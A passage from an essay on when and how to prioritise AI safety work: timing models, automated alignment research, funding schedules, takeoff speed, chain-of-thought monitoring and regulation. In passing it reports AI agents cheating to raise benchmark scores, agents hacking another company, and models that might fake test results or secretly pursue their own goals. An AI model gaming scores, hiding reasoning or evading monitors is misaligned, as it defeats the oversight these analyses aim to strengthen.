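Ord described five such effects in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay from July 2014.

| Effect | Why timing matters | An example in AI safety | Do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help | A researcher spends ten years on safeguards for one kind of AI, and companies build another | Later |
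| Course setting | Correcting a wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens | A funder checks whether the field needs more theorists before paying to train 200 of them | Earlier |
| Self-improvement | A lasting gain in ability pays off in every later year | A policy adviser learns how companies train models | Earlier |
| Growth | Work now can produce more workers or money later | A lecturer starts a safety course, and some of her students go on to teach it | Earlier |
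| Serial depth | Some work has stages that people can't do at the same time | Scientists need a theory of deception in AI before they can design a test from it, and regulators need the test before they can require it | Earlier |

Ord thought these effects could make research on a specific danger less than a tenth as valuable now as later, because the researcher could easily choose the wrong danger or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. They could also make work on growth or on the field's direction ten times as valuable now as later. He therefore advised people to spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave more of the research on particular risks to the decades after that. Nearsightedness is least of a problem for money and political influence, since their owners can use them on whatever turns out to matter most.

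He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins the subject academic respect or gives a young movement something concrete to offer. He was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that such work needs only a couple of years' head start.

Ord's advice depended on the date, and the decade he was writing about is over. He used a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, and the most prominent researchers expected it in 2050. He guessed that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later. At 20% growth a year, which is within the range that MacAskill and Taylor give for effective altruism, that would take about 25 years, which fits a 2040 deadline. If only five years remain, the same hour would produce only about two and a half. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem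 now, since researchers can experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Both changes make direct research more attractive than it was in 2014, at least for people who expect AI soon.

### What an uncertain deadline adds

Ord's essay mostly treats the deadline as decades away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, modelled the case where the deadline is unknown. He also assumed that extra work on a problem helps less as the total grows, and that more people will join the field over time.

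The model compares two scenarios. In S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of the report, so by 2035. In L, it arrives in the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt left out the possibility that it comes later still, because work done now would then matter less. For either scenario X, the value of one more unit of work is:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

Here p(X) is the probability of the scenario and m(X) is the chance that the extra unit solves the problem. He argued that returns are roughly logarithmic when people have very little idea how hard a problem is. That gives:

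m(X) ∝ n(X) ÷ r(X)

The term r(X) is all the relevant work that people will have done by the deadline, past and future. The term n(X) is how relevant a unit of today's work will turn out to be, which is where nearsightedness enters. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives:

v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Suppose people will do 1,000 researcher-years of work before advanced AI if it arrives early and 20,000 if it arrives late, and today's work is equally relevant in both cases. One more researcher-year is then worth 20 times as much if AI arrives early. If the odds are 4 to 1 against early arrival, a researcher-year aimed at early arrival is still worth 20 ÷ 4 = 5 times as much as one aimed at late arrival.

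Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, S to L | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, S to L | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, L to S | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done by 2015, L to S | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians in the first three rows multiply to 3.3, so extra work on early arrival would be about three times as valuable.

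That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the work done so far then means 1% more at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so the only thing that matters besides probability is how much work people have already done, h(X):

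v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [h(L) ÷ h(S)]

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. This version assumes that growth never levels off, which favours late arrival and is probably unrealistic. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. He concluded that early and late arrival deserved similar amounts of attention, and that the field might be putting too little work into the early case.

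His main reason was neglectedness, since only people working today can prepare for early arrival. He also suspected that people avoid the early case because they hate to look foolish. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will very probably seem to have wasted those years in hindsight.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Combining the lowest estimate in each of the first three rows gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the calculation should use the average of 1 ÷ r, not one divided by the average of r. In the example above, suppose late arrival is equally likely to follow 2,000 researcher-years of work or 38,000. The average is still 20,000, but an extra year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be 3,800, because it would add so much more in the 2,000 case. The advantage of early work then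 falls from 20 to 3.8, and at odds of 4 to 1 against, late work is slightly better. The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra year fell with the square root of the work done, the original advantage would be about 4.5 instead of 20, and early work would be only slightly better at the same odds.

The conclusion has held up better than the estimates. The median odds of 0.22 imply only an 18% chance that AI arrives by 2035, given that it arrives by 2085. Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's median dates for their milestones are now well before 2035, and Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038.

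### Work that can't be hurried

The 2015 model can be reduced to a simple rule of doing the work for early arrival now and leaving the rest for later. The rule suits work that people can do in parallel. If a late arrival will require 40 researcher-years of testing, 40 testers can do it in a year, once they know what they are testing. The rule fails for work that takes a long time no matter how many people do it.

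Ord's Forethought essay lists many projects of this kind, including founding a research field, building a movement, completing a doctorate and rising through a government department. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to hire them. If Dafoe had waited until officials wanted the advice, hardly anyone could have given it, and a large grant could not have produced people with ten years' experience.

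Some of these projects prepare mainly for late arrival and still have to start now, at the risk that AI arrives before they have an effect. Ord weighed this risk for a book. He had thought it was too late to write another after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, and then a year or more after publication. Ord estimates a one-in-five chance that AI will arrive before then. Since the book would still keep 80% of its value, he now thinks he had overrated the argument against writing one.

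Readers with a different forecast can redo the calculation. If there is an even chance of automated AI research within five years, as Greenblatt estimates, a book that would be useless after that point keeps half its expected value, so it has to be twice as good as work that is useful immediately. That is a serious penalty, but much smaller than the common advice to ignore slow work would suggest.

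Delaying the book doesn't avoid the penalty. If the chance of arrival stays the same in each five-year period, an author who starts in five years has a 64% chance of finishing in time on Ord's figures, and 25% on Greenblatt's. Waiting would make sense only if she could write a much better book later. The calculation also treats the project as worthless until it is finished. That is fair for a book, but too harsh for a new research field, because its early members can do research and advise officials while the field is still being built.

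*We need unhobbled donors*, a forum post about funding, applies the same reasoning to institutions. An organisation needs years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies, and money given late can't easily replace those years. The post concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. This argument is most convincing for organisations that can change what they work on.

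The expected date of arrival isn't enough to decide when to start a task. A planner also needs to know the least time the task could take and how much better she could do it later. Safeguards for an unknown future design can wait, because researchers would be guessing now and could build them quickly once they know the design. Training the people who will build those safeguards has to start now, even though both tasks prepare for the same late arrival.

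### Leaving research to AI systems

A newer argument for waiting is that AI systems will soon do much of the safety research themselves. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a very short time, and that humans are too slow and scarce to do it all. AI that matched the best human experts at alignment research could do the work much faster. If such AI is two years away, spending those years on a problem it could solve in a week would mostly be a waste.

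AI companies are already handing much of their own research to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The companies expect to hand over the whole process in 2027 or 2028. People still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

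Agents have also done well on some alignment problems. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weaker one and 1 if it reaches its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per hour of each copy's work. The copies also raised their scores by cheating in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production.

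*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives broader evidence from agents working on known faults such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safeguards. The agents' best methods beat proposals from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The comparison favoured the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and one attempt, while the agents could keep improving their methods against a benchmark.

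In both studies, the agents had a score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, but they judge others badly without knowing it. Alignment research has many of this second kind, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to test substitutes, such as a model's honesty in an artificial setting, and then decide how much the results show about how a system would behave once released.

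Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, they might give a file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested.

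Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers each halve the odds of this. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But copies of one AI may have written all ten, relying on the same theory of how models behave. Each paper could be correct if the theory holds, but if there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing, the risk is about 5%.

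People therefore have to do some alignment work before handing the rest over to AI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) says that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that does it is itself alignment work, and would be the last such work people do. He doubts they could do it well without better understanding what might go wrong.

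Greenblatt is more hopeful. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), he suggests that the first AI systems in charge wouldn't have to be perfect, because systems that were aligned and wise enough would make their successors more so. Given a good start, he thinks they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over rival projects, such as a month. He still expects a rushed handover to be very dangerous and would much prefer more time. His hope also depends on the first systems doing good work on hard conceptual problems that people can't check, so Conitzer's objection still applies. Greenblatt's approach makes the last human task smaller, but people would still have to complete it before the handover.

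The sources suggest roughly this order:

| Can mostly wait for better AI, or go to agents now | People need to make progress on first |
|---|---|
| Improving fixes for known faults that have good benchmarks | Designing evaluations that measure the right thing |
| Running many variations of an experiment | Finding out whether the AI researchers are themselves trustworthy |
| Writing research code and generating test scenarios | Learning to judge research that people can't easily check |
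| Monitoring large numbers of outputs for known kinds of misbehaviour | Working out how to combine evidence that shares the same assumptions |

Anthropic agrees about the first item on the right, and says the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. For the other items, Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that researchers could run now. In one, researchers would give agents the records of a research project that finished after the agents' training data ends, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. In another, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them.

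The work in the left-hand column still needs some preparation. In *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, including coming up with ideas. He thought many safety processes were ready for the first kind of automation, but doubted that the AI of the time could manage the second. Researchers could still prepare for AI that could. Someone who postpones a set of experiments can use the time to build the system that will run them.

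Whether to leave a task to future AI also depends on how important the task is. Suppose a result would be worth 100 units if it came in time. Getting it now would take 10 units' worth of human effort, while a future AI could get it for 1. There is a 70% chance that a reliable enough AI will be available before the result is needed. Doing the work now yields a net 90 units, and waiting yields an average of 0.7 × 99, or about 69. Waiting is better only if the chance is above about 91%. For a result worth 15 units that takes the same effort, waiting is better, because it yields 9.8 units and doing the work now yields 5. It therefore makes more sense to leave minor problems to AI than vital ones, even if AI is equally likely to solve both.

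### How fast to spend the money

Each year, a funder can spend her money on safety or invest it and spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who controls all the money for the field. Each year she spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as preparation increases. The best spending schedule maximizes the chance of success, averaged over possible AGI arrival dates and discounted for the risk that something else makes the work useless.

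The table shows the best average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for the hard cases, so those appear as ranges.

| How hard success is | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

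They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%, which was too little in every case. Underspending does the most harm when advanced AI is near. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule does 39% better if difficulty is medium and the median arrival date is 2030, but less than 2% better if success is hard and the median is 2050.

AI's arrival date has the largest effect on how fast to spend, and it also changes how the problem's difficulty affects that decision. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is coming soon, but slower spending if it is coming late. The reason for waiting is probably that a small fund would have little effect on a hard problem, so it is better to let the fund grow until additional spending makes more difference.

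Other inputs matter too:

- Starting wealth. A funder with ten times the money should spend a much larger share of it straight away, because she can reach the steep part of the curve at once.
- Diminishing returns. The less the value of each extra dollar falls within a year, the faster she should spend.
- Other dangers. The likelier it is that something else makes the work useless, the less reason she has to save.
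- Growth of the fund. If the money will grow more slowly, she should spend a smaller share of it each year.
- Warning. If she will know six months ahead that AGI is coming, and can spend a tenth of her money in that time, the overall result improves by 36%. Surprisingly, expecting such a warning also makes it best to spend more beforehand.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of his estimates, and sometimes no more than that. His estimate of $4 billion in starting money soon proved wrong. It was a share of the wealth that the effective altruism movement could draw on, and over half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after publication. Halving the starting money lowers the model's result by 31%.

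A different model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives much slower spending, with a best rate that never exceeds 5% a year even when AGI is expected very soon. The post acknowledges that its model isn't correct. In both models, the best rate is higher when AI is closer, but the rates differ about sevenfold, so a funder can rely on the direction more than on any particular percentage.

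Cook and Corlouer left the effect of AI on safety research out of their model and didn't expect it to matter much, but it matters a good deal more now. At Anthropic's figure of $22 an hour, $100 million would buy about 4.5 million hours of an AI agent's time, or more than 2,000 working years. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Hobbhahn urges funders to back projects that can use AI labour on that scale. He thinks they should aim to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year across the field over the next two to three years.

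AI labour will probably get better and cheaper, which is a reason to save some money for it. But AI agents can only do useful safety work if people have already designed good evaluations and built organisations that can direct thousands of agents. Both take time, and spending more later can't make up for a late start. A funder who accepts this should pay for the people and the preparation now, and keep a reserve for computing. She also needs to be able to spend the reserve quickly, because a six-month warning is no use if her grants take six months to approve.

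## Speed of progress, who leads and what kind of system is built

A funder who saves money for the last six months before advanced AI arrives is assuming those months will be calm enough to spend it well. That depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast capabilities grow once AI does most AI research. What she should fund could also depend on who builds the leading system, whether it resembles today's language models, and how much governments are willing to do. All four unknowns are related to the arrival date, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

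### How fast takeoff could be

AI could speed up its own development through three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, and the improved systems run on chips companies already own, so a gain can feed back within weeks. In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips, but manufacturers need many months to produce them. In the chip production loop, AI helps build more chip factories, which takes years. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster loops first. An intelligence explosion driven by software could happen inside one company's data centres, where outsiders would see little of it, while one driven by chip production would require construction that other countries could photograph.

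Whether the software loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, software that is twice as good does twice as much of it, and computing power for experiments never runs short. Let r be the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research done so far. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months:

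| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15½ years |

After the first six months, the three cases look the same. In practice, a shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow progress even if r is high.

If takeoff is fast, safety depends on work finished beforehand, such as securing models against theft, testing monitoring systems and agreeing when to stop. If it is slow, institutions can learn as they go. For a legislator, a fast takeoff favors writing detailed rules now, because an agency that revises its rules each year might make its first revision too late. A slow takeoff favors creating the agency, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. Takeoff speed also changes what some technical researchers should prioritize, because several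 methods for preventing takeover rely on weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, and these methods work less well if each new model is far more capable than the last. A company should protect its models from theft whether takeoff is fast or slow.

Forethought argues that a slow takeoff helps most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophes such as pandemics as the problems that would benefit most, followed by concentration of power, damage to public reasoning and corruption of human values. Someone working on pandemics can therefore leave more of the work until later if she expects a slow takeoff. Someone worried that people will lock in bad values has less reason to wait, because warning time doesn't help much if few people see a problem.

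The best recent evidence on speed covers one company, Anthropic. Researchers spent 11 weeks studying its internal data and interviewing staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted.

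Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Progress in the models only doubled, so either people overestimate how much AI helps them or much of the extra work doesn't lead to better models. METR nonetheless saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

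OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Even so, faster research could outpace the work of measuring new capabilities and testing safeguards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November.

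If the rate of progress doubled once and stayed there, a ten-year wait would shrink to five years. An intelligence explosion would require the rate to keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

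Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, relays the objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from even faster growth in its spending on computing. METR ruled out only a faster rise in training compute, so the objection could still be right about the computing that runs experiments and research agents. If it is, progress should slow when Anthropic can no longer buy capacity so quickly. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the progress could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

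Ord thought in July, four months before METR's report, that self-improvement would probably not cause an explosion, though he found one credible. He told Wiblin that much depends on whether progress needs only small improvements to existing methods, which AI may manage, or rare creative ideas. He also said that a superintelligent system fresh from training might resemble a brilliant new graduate, and could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience needed for a senior role. An official planning for unemployment may therefore have years longer to prepare than a security team guarding against a system that can already hack its way out of a data centre.

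Both answers are still credible, but a takeoff too fast for yearly revisions deserves more weight than it did before November. Emergency powers would help the legislator if takeoff is that fast and have little downside if it is slower, so she has good reason to set them up now, whatever she decides about the detailed rules.

### Who builds the leading system

Suppose a policy researcher who speaks Chinese has three job offers. One is from the safety team at an American AI company, one from a congressional office and one from an institute that works with Chinese AI researchers. Which job is best depends on who will be in the lead when it matters:

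| Leader | Company safety team | Congressional office | Institute working with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | Can put safeguards straight into the leading system | Can help write laws that bind the leader | Little direct influence |
| US government project | Useful if the project takes over the company and keeps its staff | Can press for oversight and limits on who commands the AI | Useful mainly for a deal between governments |
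| Chinese developer | Published methods may carry over, but relationships won't | Can work on export controls and treaties, but not bind the leader | Can reach the people making the decisions |

The answer changes her choice. It matters much less to someone who develops and publishes a general method for monitoring AI agents, since any of the three could adopt the method.

Forethought thinks that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be the one to develop transformative AI. China's chances are better at later dates, especially if it can make its own advanced chips.

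For now, the United States has the advantage in computing. Forethought noted in January that the country controlled the supply chains for AI hardware, which makes a Chinese lead in the next year or two look unlikely. That advantage depends partly on US export controls, and it is unclear how well they work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China, and a bipartisan push for stricter controls.

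The US government has meanwhile become more involved without running its own project. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration as already approving, in effect, advanced models before their release. A White House body called the SI Force has also given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The congressional job is therefore more valuable than the table suggests, even if a private company stays in the lead.

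A developer that isn't in the lead can still matter if it publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It then can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. The best open models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. If open models stay only months behind, a safeguard that works only on a company's own servers gives the world only a few months of protection. Funders who expect this should put more into defences that work whoever runs the model, such as fixing software flaws, while those who expect the gap to widen can put more into safeguards at the leading companies.

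Ord told Wiblin that if advanced AI is two years away, there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to the American projects, but if it is ten years away, building one could be the most important thing to do.

### Whether it will resemble today's models

Today's leading systems are language models, which learn first from human writing, and many of them work through a problem in written steps before answering. These steps, called a chain of thought, give overseers something to read. If a model writes that it intends to fake a test result, a monitor can catch it before it acts. Developers could lose this advantage by training language models to reason in internal numbers instead of words, or by moving to a different kind of system altogether. Some safety research would survive either change, and some probably would not:

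| Work | If language models stop reasoning in words | If a different kind of system wins |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read written reasoning | Mostly useless | Useless unless the new system also reasons in words |
| Tools for examining the inside of today's networks | More important than now | May fail completely |
| Tests of how a system behaves | Usable, with less to check them against | Usable after some redesign |
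| Computer security and limits on what AI can access | Still useful | Still useful |
| Rules for audits and release | Still useful | Still useful if they don't define AI by today's methods |

A doctoral student choosing between building monitors and studying what goes on inside the network should consider how long models will keep reasoning in words. If they do so for the next ten years, better monitors could be among the most useful things she could build, but if they stop in two years, she should study the network instead. The answer doesn't affect what a security engineer should work on.

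The recent evidence is mostly testimony. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), advocates of regulation say that models are doing more work by themselves and revealing less about their reasoning. One advocate, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. Such remarks don't show how much readable reasoning has been lost or how soon the rest might disappear. The date when advanced AI arrives is a useful clue to what kind of system it will be, since AI that comes within a few years will probably be a language model.

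Preserving readable AI reasoning is another possible target, and it meets Cotton-Barratt's three conditions for a good one fairly well. A handful of companies control how the leading models reason, overseers would lose a great deal if they could no longer read that reasoning, and few people in AI safety doubt that readable reasoning is better. Ord goes further than most, arguing that research that made AI reasoning unreadable in exchange for a large gain in ability could be among the most harmful ever done. He wants researchers to see such work as shameful, and he cites human genetic engineering as a precedent. Around 1900, intellectuals widely assumed that societies would redesign future generations once they knew how, but by the time they could, people had largely stopped wanting to.

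The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because an AI company that gave up a more efficient way of reasoning could fall behind within months, while a country that declined to breed cleverer citizens faced no such immediate loss. A norm is more likely to hold if all the leading companies adopt it together or a government requires it.

### How far governments will go

Anyone who writes a safety plan has to assume how much governments will do. The amount of political will affects which measures are possible, and therefore which preparations are useful:

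| Political will | What becomes possible | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Low: companies act voluntarily | Outside auditors, short delays, safeguards that cost little | Cheap safeguards, and staff who can persuade managers to use them |
| Medium: one country passes a strong law | Compulsory testing, power to block a model, limits on the pace of progress | Draft standards and trained evaluators |
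| High: the main powers reach an agreement | Holding back superintelligence for years | Ways to verify compliance, and contacts in both governments |

American policy is mostly at the low level. AP reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

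Three bills now before Congress would move the country to the medium level. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model.
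- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and insist on human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

Takeoff speed affects how much such limits would achieve. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes Amodei's outline for a law, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would cut the pace of progress by half or more if software would otherwise double in quality every two months, but would barely slow it if doubling would otherwise take four years.

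The arrival date matters too, because most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If the Act became law in January 2027, the delayed measures would begin in July 2028. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then. Someone who takes early arrival seriously should therefore care more about shortening the delay than about most of the bill's details.

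It is uncertain whether any of the three will pass. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and an exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily in how more than half of voters chose. But overriding a presidential veto takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in September that Trump had called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Supporters will need either his signature or many Republican votes, but the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

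Plans that need a high level of will are much more ambitious. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July, would hold back superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that it is a proposal, not a prediction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty and acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because a race to superintelligence is the greater danger. Amodei, by contrast, thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. People who disagree about how close China is will therefore tend to disagree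 about a treaty.

An engineer choosing between devices for verifying a treaty and cheap safeguards for companies needs to consider how much political will there is likely to be. Suppose the devices would be worth ten times as much as the safeguards if governments wanted a treaty, and nothing if they didn't. She should then work on the devices if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that governments will want one. Political will matters less to the choice of someone who trains evaluators, because companies need evaluators for voluntary audits and regulators would need them to enforce a law.

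The engineer's estimate should account for how quickly the mood in Washington can change. Agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in July, and within five months vague calls for action had turned into detailed bills. Another incident could create demand for a treaty much faster than anyone could invent the means to verify it. Ord thinks many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day on the problem. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually found they could prove they had destroyed bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them.

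### Why the unknowns can't be judged one at a time

Forethought's descriptions of three possible dates show how closely the unknowns are tied together:

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Takeoff | Likely leader | Kind of system | Governments and society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Probably fast and driven by software | One of today's leading US companies | Probably today's kind | Little adoption outside software, no binding international agreements |
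| 2035 | Probably slower | Probably American, possibly Chinese, perhaps a new company or a government | Today's methods may have reached their limits | About a decade of experience with AI |
| 2045 | Probably slower than in 2027 | The US or China, about equally likely | Harder to predict | AI built deeply into the economy |

The arrival date of advanced AI and the speed of progress afterwards are linked partly because they share a cause. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive to find, advanced AI will arrive later and progress will be slower afterwards. Learning that AI will arrive late therefore makes slow progress afterwards more likely, and vice versa.

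To see how this affects a calculation, suppose a funder gives early arrival a 30% chance. She expects a fast takeoff with 70% probability if AI comes early and 20% if it comes late:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Late arrival | 14% | 56% | 70% |
| Total | 35% | 65% | 100% |

If she treated the two unknowns as independent, she would multiply 30% by 35% and get a 10.5% chance of early arrival with a fast takeoff, half the true figure. She would then spend too little on emergency measures for that case.

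She can also make the opposite mistake and count new evidence twice. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if AI is coming early as if it is coming late, whatever the takeoff speed. Her probability of early arrival should rise from 30% to 56%. That alone raises her probability of a fast takeoff from 35% to 48%, because early arrival usually brings one. If she then treats the same report as separate evidence for a fast takeoff and raises the figure again, she reaches 62%. Findings like METR's do bear on both questions, so she has to estimate how likely the finding would be under each combination of early or late arrival and fast or slow takeoff, then update all four probabilities together.

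Reasons for caring about a scenario can also be counted twice. A funder might double her estimate of leverage for early arrival because it is more dangerous, then double it again for a fast takeoff. If early arrival is more dangerous mainly because takeoff would be fast, she has counted one danger twice. MacAskill and Taylor's estimates of the value of the future at each date already allow for China's influence, so multiplying them by a further penalty for a Chinese lead would count that influence twice.

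The links between unknowns also affect plans that need several things to go right. *we need breadth first ai safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends and argues that all eight are much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. If they tended to hold or fail together, the figure could be as high as 90%. A backup plan is still worth having, but it adds little if it fails in the same circumstances as the first. For example, a second way of monitoring language models would not protect against a different kind of system.

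Whether these links hold also depends on why AI arrives late. If the research proves difficult, takeoff will probably be slow. If governments impose a moratorium, companies might keep accumulating chips while many developers wait just below the permitted limit, a danger that Ord acknowledges although he favours a moratorium. Takeoff could then be fast once the ban ended. Ord suggests also restricting the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. A funder whose forecast for AI's arrival moves from 2030 to 2038 should therefore find out why before she cuts spending on emergency measures.

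## Not knowing how hard the safety problem is

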